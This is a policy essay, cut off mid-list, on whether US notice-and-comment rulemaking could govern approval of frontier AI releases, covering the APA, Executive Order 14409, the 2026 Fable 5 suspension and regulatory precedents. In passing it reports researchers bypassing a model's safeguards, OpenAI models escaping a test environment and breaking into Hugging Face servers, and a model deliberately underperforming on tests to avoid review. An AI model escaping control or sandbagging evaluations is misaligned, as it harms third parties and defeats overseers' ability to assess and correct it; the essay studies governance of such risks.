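# Notice-and-comment rulemaking as a model for approving frontier AI deployments

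## What notice-and-comment rulemaking is, and how it differs from approving a model

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the usual way US federal agencies make binding regulations. An agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues the regulation with its reasons. The procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that sets how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review both. Congress designed the procedure for general rules. The APA treats permission to release one AI model as a decision in a particular case, and most of the difficulty in using the procedure for AI comes from this difference.

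A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, observes that this standard changes over time, so lawmakers usually define the term by the computing power used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to outsiders to use, modify or copy, but not when it provides the model mainly for testing. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers use computing power as a proxy for capability because developers can count operations in advance, but generally cannot measure what a model can do until they have trained it, and some of its uses may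 stay unknown even then.

The case for a public role in releases, whatever form it takes, rests on who bears the risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property, because a model helped someone build a weapon, carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Most of the people at risk from such an incident have no contract with the developer and no say in the model's launch date. Some developers accept this argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI wanted the rules to include evaluation gates before deployment.

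### The steps of section 553

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the whole procedure in about a page. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, giving the time, place and nature of the proceeding and the legal authority for the rule. The notice must also give either the substance of the proposal or a description of the issues, so an agency can comply without publishing a full draft. Since 2023 it has also had to point to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. An agency need not publish a notice at all if it names the people the rule would bind and serves them personally, or if they already have actual notice. Frontier developers are few enough for an agency to name them all, so a legislator who wanted the wider public involved would do well to remove this exception.

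The agency must then let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments", and it may choose whether to hear anyone in person. Section 553 does not define an interested person, and in practice anybody may write. It also sets no minimum length for the comment period. The thirty days that people often associate with the procedure belong to a later step. Other statutes set minimums for particular programmes, and a court may object to a period too short for useful comment.

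After the comments come in, the agency must consider "the relevant matter presented" and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its "basis and purpose". The duty to reply to comments comes from the courts, not from those words. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments", and for authority it cited two earlier judgments, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) and *Thompson v. Clark* (1984), rather than a clause of the Act. If an agency doesn't answer a serious objection, a judge has little reason to believe that it considered the relevant matter. The reply required depends on how significant a comment is, not on how many people send it. A thousand identical postcards may call for one line in reply, while a single letter showing that the agency's test gives false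 results calls for a proper answer. Although the Act asks for a concise statement, the one for a contested rule can run to hundreds of pages.

Finally, an agency must publish a substantive rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, so that people can prepare. A rule that grants an exemption or relieves a restriction may take effect at once, so a rule lifting a ban on some class of models would not have to wait. Any interested person may also petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. *Legal Considerations* puts the usual time from first notice to final text at several months to several years.

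The exemptions are broad. Matters involving military affairs, foreign affairs or the government's own business are exempt from all of section 553. The other exemptions remove only the duties of notice and comment, unless another statute requires them.

- **Military and foreign affairs functions.** An approval scheme under the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Department of War, would have a fair claim to this one.
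- **Agency management and personnel, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts.** The terms on which the government itself buys access to a model fall here.
- **Interpretative rules.** With these an agency tells the public how it reads a statute or a regulation.
- **General statements of policy.** An agency announces how it means to use its discretion.
- **Rules of agency organisation, procedure or practice.** An example would be the format in which developers file their test results.
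- **Good cause.** An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and gives its reasons briefly in the rule; how freely agencies do so bears on whether rules can keep up with AI.

The exemptions for guidance matter because they let an agency reverse its reading of a law without inviting comment. *Perez* arose because the Department of Labor repeatedly changed its position on whether federal wage-and-hour law protected mortgage-loan officers. It said in letters of 1999 and 2001 that the law did, in 2006 that it did not, and in 2010 that it did after all. The department never invited comment on any of these readings, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to for the last reversal. An interpretative rule does, however, lack the force of law. An AI regulator could likewise announce its reading of what counts as an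 adequate safety test and withdraw it two years later, and nobody outside the agency would have a right to be heard on either occasion.

### Why permission for one model is not a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act divides agency decisions into rules and orders, and the notice-and-comment requirements of Section 553 apply only to rules. A rule is an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the final disposition of any other matter, "including licensing", and a license includes any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration" or other form of permission. If Congress forbade companies to release a frontier model without an agency's consent, that consent would be a license, and the decision to grant or refuse it would be an order, so Section 553 would not apply to it.

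The procedural requirements that do apply to approvals are rather thin, unless Congress adds to them. Section 554 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires trial-like procedures, but only where another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. Even then, it exempts decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections", which could cover a good part of model evaluation. Section 558 requires an agency to handle an application for a legally required licence within a reasonable time and with "due regard" for interested parties and people the decision would harm. Under section 555, an agency that turns down a written application must briefly state its grounds, usually only to the applicant. None of these provisions gives outsiders a general right to read the file and submit comments.

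The federal government's current review of models falls outside even section 558, which does not apply if no law requires a licence. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a framework through which developers may give the government early access to their models, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Critics doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as licensing in practice, and the government had still not published the framework when Conner wrote in October 2026.

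The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), a guide written when the statute was new, helps explain why Congress gave the public a voice in rules but not in licences. Rulemaking is "essentially legislative in nature" because it looks to the future and deals mainly with policy. Adjudication, the making of orders, settles the past or present rights of particular people, often on disputed facts. The *Manual* gives airman certificates and radio broadcasting licences as examples of adjudication. Many people may have something useful to say about how good a pilot's eyesight should be, but hardly anyone can help establish whether a particular pilot passed the test.

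Permission to release a model is better classed as an order than as a rule, because Congress named licensing in the definition of an order and approval in the definition of a licence, and a court would need a strong reason to disregard both. A lawyer could still argue that it is a rule. A rule may apply to a single company, and the definition of a rule includes the approval "for the future" of such things as rates, prices, facilities and services. The Department of Justice conceded an "apparent overlapping" between this and the definition of a licence, and it considered setting the future rates of one named utility to be rulemaking. A model that customers reach over the internet might count as a service. The lawyer could add that weighing a model's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe is far more like making policy than like giving an eyesight test, and the *Manual* does recommend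 asking what considerations the agency has to weigh. Congress could settle the matter by writing a comment period into any statute that creates the approval.

### Comment on the standards, or comment on each model

"Notice and comment for deployments" can therefore mean two proposals. Under the first, the public would comment on the standards that every frontier model must meet, and an agency, or a tester it licenses, would then apply them to each model without further public involvement. This is how section 553 already works. Under the second, the public would comment on each model before its release, which would attach the steps of section 553 to a licence. The APA provides no ready-made procedure for this.

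The FRONTIER Act provides for both rulemaking and decisions about individual models, although it would not create a general requirement of prior approval. Every regulation under the bill would be subject to section 553, including its exemptions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks, rules for licensing independent verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to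 court, but the summary mentions no comment period for anyone else. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23, 2026.

In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder wants to release a model called Tamarack, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Tamarack turns out to be unusually good at finding flaws in old industrial software, including the software that runs the pumps at water-treatment plants. Alder plans to sell access over the internet, with filters that block requests for help with attacks.

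If the agency takes comment on the standards, it publishes a draft rule a year before Tamarack exists. Under the draft, a model that can break into a test network unaided may go on sale only if its filters stop 99 percent of attempts at misuse. Water utilities write that 99 percent is far too low when an attacker can try a thousand times. A small developer writes that the test would cost more than its payroll. The agency raises the figure to 99.9 percent, answers both letters and issues the rule. When Tamarack arrives, the agency tests it, finds that its filters stop 99.93 percent of attempts and approves the release. The public doesn't hear about the model until then. Nobody had commented on pumps, because a year earlier nobody knew that a model would have this particular skill.

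If the agency takes comment on each model, it publishes a notice about Tamarack itself. The notice describes what the model can do, how it scored, what safeguards Alder proposes and why the agency is inclined to approve it, and people have 30 days to respond. The utilities write that their members need six months to replace the pump software. A university laboratory reports that the filters fail when the request is in Welsh. One of Alder's competitors calls for much more study, which the agency may suspect is meant to delay a rival. The agency then decides, and has to explain what it made of each serious point. It has learned about the pump software and the Welsh requests, which it would otherwise have missed, but the process has delayed the release by a month or more and shown potential attackers which pumps to target.

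How much comment on each model adds depends on how exact the standard is. Once the rule sets the figure at 99.9 percent, people can dispute little except whether the agency measured properly and whether the number was the right one. The FRONTIER Act uses a much looser standard, under which mitigation of risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that to Tamarack, somebody would have to decide how much the discovery of old flaws is worth to the people who fix them, and how much danger to the water supply it justifies. Comments on the general rule could hardly have settled that a year earlier. A loose standard moves the policy choice into the individual decision, on which the APA gives the public no right to comment. An exact standard keeps the choice in the rule, but it goes out of date quickly. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of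 American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The government had to keep revising the figure as commercial machines overtook it.

An agency can be required to give reasons without holding a comment period, and that requirement may well be the more valuable of the two. With a comment period alone, an agency can collect ten thousand letters and do what it always meant to do. If it must also justify its decision, it has to respond to the utilities' letter by either granting the six months or explaining, in a document that a judge can read, why the risk to the pumps is acceptable. Reasons also help people who never wrote in. After a refusal, Alder knows what to fix, and the next applicant knows what the agency worries about. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*,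 asks for reasons without asking for public comment on each model. She wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, each with a written rationale tied to published standards, and developers to have a right of appeal. That would discipline the agency, but the agency still would not have learned about the Welsh. Written reasons may also be dishonest, since officials can compose them afterwards for a decision they made on other grounds.

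There are now four competing views on how the United States should decide on releases of frontier AI models. Under the first, government experts in the executive branch would review a model confidentially before its release and keep their methods secret, as in Executive Order 14409. Under the second, the agency would publish each proposed release, take comments on it and give written reasons before the model is released. Under the third, the public would comment only on the general rules, and regulators or licensed testers would apply them. Under the fourth, developers could release their models without any prior government approval.

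## The case for confidential review by the executive

The United States government already uses the first of these approaches, confidential review by its own experts. Supporters have written little to defend it, so most of the argument has to come from the executive order behind it and from what officials said while carrying it out.

The case for confidential review starts with national security. In Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments". He also refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and wanted the best technology "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats". He offered private review as an alternative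 to regulation.

Dangerous capabilities can appear with little warning. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the company shared it only with selected partners because it feared misuse. Nobody had a rule ready for such a model. An agency that began writing one that week would have needed at least months, and the developer might have replaced the model before the rule took effect.

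The order also requires the government to keep its benchmark of cyber capabilities classified. It gives no reason, but a supporter could point to the risks of disclosure. A serious test of whether a model can break into a power company's network has to contain realistic targets and methods of attack, so anyone who read it would learn which weaknesses the NSA worries about. A developer could also train a model to do well on the test, or to do badly on it to avoid review.

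The order uses "trusted partners", chosen jointly by the government and the developer, instead of public comment. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. In the Tamarack example, the water utilities would get the model before any attacker did and could use it to find the flaws in their pump software. For a utility chosen as a partner, this is much more valuable than a right to comment.

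Finally, someone must be able to stop a release within days, or even hours. Neither Congress nor an agency that has to publish a proposal and read the replies can act that fast. The Commerce Department can, as it showed in June.

### How the practice took shape in 2026

The order of June 2 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The director of the NSA would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. A draft that the president abandoned in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The government's access comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone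 design a pathogen might fall below the threshold if its cyber capabilities were weak.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. The benchmark and the framework were not due until August. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos, with fewer, went to a small group working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

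Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit over the government's records. Anthropic cut off access for all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

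Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable's users regained access on July 1, 19 days after losing it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's explanation that the government had requested the limited launch, and a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release, though no published law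 required OpenAI to seek permission.

### The law behind the June 12 directive

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented. The letter could apply to people inside the United States because the deemed-export rule, as Lawfare explains, treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

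Export-control law suits a government that wants to act quickly because Congress has exempted it from most of the APA. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 2018, exempts the department's export-control functions from notice and comment and from the lighter duties that the APA attaches to licences and other orders in sections 554 to 558. It also exempts them from court review under sections 701 to 706, including arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a judge checks that an agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally.

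The two exceptions concern penalties. The President must also notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them. These exemptions are sensible because if the government published a proposal to restrict exports of a machine and took comments for 30 days, sellers would spend the 30 days shipping it. This reasoning applies fairly well to restricting a model that foreign attackers might download or misuse, but less well to deciding whether Americans may use a product.

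The list of exemptions does not include section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can still sue for the records of a decision even though they had no right to comment on it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the June letter fitted the law it cited. Lawfare found the legal framework "facially plausible", but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful. The department had cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it restricted nearly all foreigners and did not explain what the military-intelligence uses were. The essay also suggested that Anthropic might have escaped the controls through an exception for widely distributed software, but the company complied instead.

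The same law determines what "voluntary" means in the executive order. The order's disclaimer of licensing begins "nothing in this section", so the order creates no new power to license models but leaves existing powers alone, and section 5 expressly preserves them. Under section 5, the order also gives no one rights enforceable in court. The June letter relied on a different statute, so it does not strictly contradict the disclaimer, although the Center for American Progress sees a "stark contradiction" between the two. But if a developer declines to take part, the department can still halt its product in an afternoon, with no hearing. Taking part does not give much protection either. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government in the weeks before launch, and it received the letter three days after launch.

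### The unpublished framework and the suit for the records

The White House finished the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, which amounted to a kind of comment period limited to three companies. On August 4 the White House showed the framework to those companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to it. The order had not designated the framework as classified, but an official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

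Outsiders know about the framework from people the White House briefed. They told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several offices would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

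Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies on August 7 and sued them on September 1. It also asked who was taking part, who the trusted partners were, and what legal authority the government relied on. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

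Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the October 30 refusal letter and its index of withheld records. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, which it withheld as privileged. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and the government argued that these names came from confidential customer lists.

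According to the letter, disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the August remark about unclassified documents. Either the government classified the framework in the meantime or the official spoke imprecisely. As of November 6, the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

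The index contains one piece of evidence in the government's favour. Its 28 messages run from June 25 to September 17, more than two a week, so officials were clearing partners steadily and without the delays that critics of licensing usually predict. But the first message predates the framework by five weeks, so the government was deciding who could use a model before it had finished writing the rules for that decision.

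### The charge of licensing without published criteria

Critics on the left and right make a similar complaint. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration is in effect licensing models, because it now decides which standards they must meet, who gets them early and when companies may sell them. It points out that without published criteria, the government could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It also fears retaliation, since the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. But it concedes that the June action may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

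The Cato Institute judges the June letter by the usual tests of the rule of law. People should be able to know the rules before they act, and officials should have clear authority and treat like cases alike. Cato points out that the public learned of the letter from Anthropic, that hardly anyone had expected the government to use export controls this way, and that other companies' models also had advanced cyber capabilities. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government has published nothing to contradict it.

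Members of Congress also had questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of June 18 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, described the action as a significant new use of export-control powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He may well be right about the law, but skipping that review fits poorly with the case for executive review, which rests on coordinated action and on expertise spread across the agencies. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying, after the controls ended, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", even though the order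 states that it does not require approval.

The government could give a better reply than either official did by pointing out that the APA accepts personal notice in place of publication and that the leading developers have all seen the framework. That answers the complaint about publicity for those developers, but not for a smaller company that may cross the threshold next year or a hospital that would like to be a trusted partner and doesn't know how to apply. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

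The critics are largely right, though only about a handful of companies. The framework does not cover developers of open models, and no one is legally required to apply for anything. But for a leading developer of closed models, this arrangement differs from a licence mostly in lacking a statute, an application form and a way to appeal.

### What the summer showed about speed and predictability

The government's supporters have a strong case on speed. The Commerce Department stopped a model three days after its release, and no procedure with a comment period could have matched that. But reversing the decision took 18 days. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government supplied its evidence only verbally. A page of written reasons would have taken the department an hour or two and let Anthropic address the concern from the first evening.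 Urgency is a good reason to act before hearing from the public, but a poor reason to withhold an explanation once the emergency has passed. By July, the government could have published its reasons with the technical details of the bypass removed.

OpenAI published that kind of account after a worse incident. In July, some of its models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that OpenAI and independent evaluators had both published detailed reports by August 26. The incident also exposes a gap in the framework, because the models were in internal testing and a review that begins when a model is almost ready for release could have come too late.

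Even companies that cooperate have so far found it hard to predict how officials will use their discretion. Anthropic was surprised after weeks of joint testing, and OpenAI had to change its launch plans. Anthropic also warned that if the government treated every narrow bypass as it had treated this one, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Releases have continued, so the government must be using some other standard, which it has yet to explain. Repeated reviews may help. After a dozen, a large developer's staff will have a fair idea of what officials want, but newcomers will lack that experience, and even the large developer may have to start again when the officials change.

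Secrecy also makes it hard to give the government credit. Its testers may have found a dangerous flaw in a model this autumn and had the developer fix it before release. That would be the best argument for confidential review, but under the present rules the public would not hear about it.

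## The case for public comment and written reasons before each release

The case for public comment on each release starts with the people a mistake would hurt, whom confidential review leaves out. If a government is going to let a company expose people to danger, those people should be able to object before the government decides.

Public comment gives people a hearing but does not require their consent. The water utilities in the Tamarack example may object and lose, but the official must address their objection before deciding. The principle is also harder to apply to AI than to a dam or a power station, whose neighbours are easy to find, because nearly everyone bears some of the risk from a frontier model, including people abroad. Many of them would also benefit from an early release, such as an engineer who could use Tamarack to repair old pump software. Section 553 lets anybody comment,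 and a procedure for single models would probably have to do the same.

Outsiders also know things that the developer and the agency do not. A docket, the public file of a proceeding, would be a good way to collect facts about the world, such as which pumps still run on old software. But to learn about flaws in the model itself, the agency would have to give some outside testers access before the comment period closed. Researchers at Amazon found the bypass in Fable 5 by using the model, after Anthropic and the government had tested it.

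### Why officials should give reasons

The Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw offers a separate defence of the duty to give reasons. In *Reasoned Administration* (2007), he pointed out that American courts require reasons mainly so that they can review a decision. As a side effect, this requirement gives comments much of their force.

Written reasons are most useful when officials record them at the time of the decision. In the *Overton Park* case, the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway route without explaining why, and the Supreme Court refused to rely on affidavits that officials wrote later for the lawsuit. Courts rarely investigate whether reasons recorded at the time were the real ones unless there is evidence of bad faith, but even insincere reasons limit what an official can do. An official who wanted to punish a developer over a contract dispute would have to give a safety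 reason that didn't apply equally to a rival's model.

Mashaw thinks reasons matter even when no court will read them, because a government that uses power over people without explaining itself treats them as objects rather than as citizens who can think. In his words, "Authority without reason is literally dehumanizing." He adds, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, that people accept the authority of unelected agency staff because they expect them to know their subject, and that an explanation is the only evidence that the staff used what they know. Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, says such an explanation should be one that free and equal citizens with very different interests could reasonably accept. A water utility's customers probably could not reasonably accept the explanation that a release will help American companies, but they might accept that the model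 will help to repair far more pumps than it endangers, if the agency had evidence for it.

Mashaw also describes a gap in American law that is closely relevant to AI. A company facing regulation can nearly always get into court, and so can nearly always get reasons for the decision. People who would benefit from regulating someone else, or who are indirectly harmed by a decision about someone else, often have no right to a hearing, court review or an explanation. The water utilities would be in that position if an agency approved Tamarack.

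Giving reasons takes work, though perhaps less than officials say. Mashaw quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's 1972 dissent, which says that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". But he concedes that judges who ask for "reasons and yet more reasons" can seriously impede regulation, so he would leave part of the duty to auditors, ombudsmen and internal codes of conduct. Under the European Union's code, officials who make the same decision about many people may send a standard explanation and give a fuller one to anyone who asks. An AI agency could do the same for minor model updates.

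### Asking for reasons but not for comment

Most of this argument would hold without a comment period, and some critics of the present system ask only for reasons, deadlines and disclosure. In August 2026, De Mooy proposed judging the government's framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

1. Which models does it cover? The government should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep only the detailed tests classified. Export rules did this for encryption, with a published limit on the length of a key.
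2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out? After a fixed maximum the developer should be free to release, unless the government invokes a named legal power and states its basis.
3. Who gets early access? Roughly 100 organisations had it in August, under criteria that nobody outside had seen.
4. What can a developer do about a decision it thinks wrong? It should get the evidence and the reasoning, a stated way out of any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority.
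5. What does the public learn? It should get prompt notice of any restriction, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

These are good questions, but most of them protect developers and their customers. Bystanders benefit mainly from the fifth, and they would learn of a decision after the government had made it.

The default to release needs more caution than De Mooy gives it. American drug law once had a similar default. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models the way the government certifies aircraft, recounts that a 1938 statute gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. Congress extended the time to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A default puts pressure on a slow agency, but if the agency is short of staff, the deadline may pass before anyone has tested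 the model properly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too little for systematic testing and asks for at least $100 million a year.

Sexton wants mandatory vetting before release, time-limited and reversible decisions, and evaluations that are "as transparent as practicable". Like De Mooy, he does not ask for a comment period. Support for a comment period on each model therefore has to come from outside AI policy, from the few areas where American law already lets the public comment on a single product.

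### Pesticides

Pesticide law is the closest precedent. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, a company generally may not sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. When a company applies to register a new active ingredient, or to change how an existing one is used, the EPA must publish a notice and give anyone 30 days to comment. According to EPA's *Public Participation Process for Registration Actions*, the notice lists the applicant, the ingredient, the proposed use and the target pests. Commenters have little else to assess, because the agency need not publish the company's test data until 30 days after it approves the product. The EPA must publish its reasons if it refuses an application, but the paragraph on approvals doesn't require it to explain them, so the law protects a rejected applicant better than someone who lives near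 where the pesticide is used.

The EPA has filled part of this gap voluntarily. It takes comments again after it has finished its risk assessment and drafted a decision. It does this for new ingredients, for first uses on food, outdoors or in homes, and for other actions of significant interest. People have 30 days to comment, or sometimes 15 if the product poses little risk or similar ones have drawn no substantive comments. The agency then answers the substantive comments and revises its documents if needed. This second round is far more useful because it gives people a risk assessment to dispute, rather than just details such as the applicant's name and address.

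A court can cancel an approval if the agency skips the comment period, as happened with dicamba, a weedkiller that evaporates and drifts onto neighbouring fields. The EPA first allowed farmers to spray it over growing crops in 2016. A court cancelled a later approval in June 2020, and within months the agency approved dicamba again without taking comments. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *The Deal with Dicamba* (2024), the EPA relied on a provision for "me-too" products, which need no comment period because they are substantially similar to something already registered. It compared two of the products with a third, Tavium, which it had approved in 2019 for its resemblance to products whose approvals the court had since cancelled. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona rejected this reasoning and cancelled all three approvals, without deciding whether dicamba was safe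 to use.

The EPA did take comments the next time. In August 2025 it proposed an approval that would have lasted at least 15 years, according to the National Agricultural Law Center (2026), and in February 2026 it granted one for two growing seasons. The comments may not have caused the change. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Allows Farmers to Resume Using Contested Dicamba Weedkiller* (2026) quotes officials who credited the "strong advocacy" of cotton and soybean farmers. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, complained that the final restrictions were looser than those the manufacturers had proposed, and that they closely matched the comments of the American Soybean Association, an EPA official's former employer. The EPA said it had halved the maximum amount farmers could spray. Both may be right, because the EPA was comparing the new terms with earlier labels and the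 Center with the manufacturers' 2024 applications.

The American Soybean Association (2026) sued over restrictions it called arbitrary, and environmental groups sued to overturn the whole approval.

Some broader evidence suggests that comments on pesticides have an effect. The Arizona Pest Management Center reported that the EPA had revised its risk models or changed a proposed decision in response to 20 percent of the comments the Center analyzed. But these comments concerned the periodic re-review of pesticides already on the market, and the Center had submitted some of them itself, so the figure may overstate the influence of comments.

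### Crops, medicines and reactors

Four other procedures let the public into decisions about single products, in quite different ways.

| Decision | Steps | Time for the public | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered crops, under the Plant Protection Act | A developer petitions the Department of Agriculture to stop regulating a crop; the department publishes the petition and then its own assessments | 60 days on the petition, usually 30 on the assessments | The petition and field data, without trade secrets |
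| Medicare national coverage decisions, under the Social Security Act | Medicare officials publish a proposed decision, take comments and reply to them in the final one | 30 days; the final decision is due 60 days later | The evidence review and the proposed reasoning |
| FDA advisory committees | Before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must consult outside experts or explain why it did not; their vote does not bind it | Written comments and at least an hour of public testimony | Briefing papers, normally two working days before the meeting |
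| Nuclear licences, under the Atomic Energy Act | Anyone whose interests a licence may affect can ask for a hearing, but must identify a specific dispute | Traditionally 60 days to ask | The application, without security details and trade secrets |

The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm went through both medical procedures, FDA approval and Medicare coverage. In November 2020 none of the FDA's 11 advisers would endorse the main trial as evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. Medicare, which decides only whether to pay, then proposed to cover Aduhelm and similar drugs solely for patients in randomised trials. In April 2022, after receiving more than 10,000 comments, it kept that restriction for drugs that, like Aduhelm, had only accelerated approval, but eased it for any that later won ordinary approval. It also dropped a condition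 that would have excluded people with Down syndrome. Of the four procedures, Medicare's is the clearest case of an agency changing its terms after comment. It is also the one in which the public could read a draft decision with reasons and the agency had to reply to comments.

With engineered crops, comments have usually achieved less. The department's legal question is whether the crop could act as a plant pest, so a comment from an organic farmer afraid of losing customers was mostly irrelevant. The department seldom, if ever, refused a petition outright, and opponents had to use environmental law instead, as they did over alfalfa. An AI statute could produce the same result if it made cyber capabilities the only ground for refusal, because the agency could then ignore a biologist's comment about pathogens.

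Nuclear hearings give outsiders the most power. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let the Byron plant in Illinois operate after local groups challenged the quality of its contractors' work. The owner did more inspections, and the board approved the plant that October. Such refusals are extremely rare, and the groups needed lawyers, experts and years to win this one.

### What a docket for one model would contain

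A docket for Tamarack could borrow the EPA's two rounds and Medicare's duty to reply. It would hold:

1. a notice, published when Alder applies, of what the model is for, who will be able to use it and which tests the agency plans to run;
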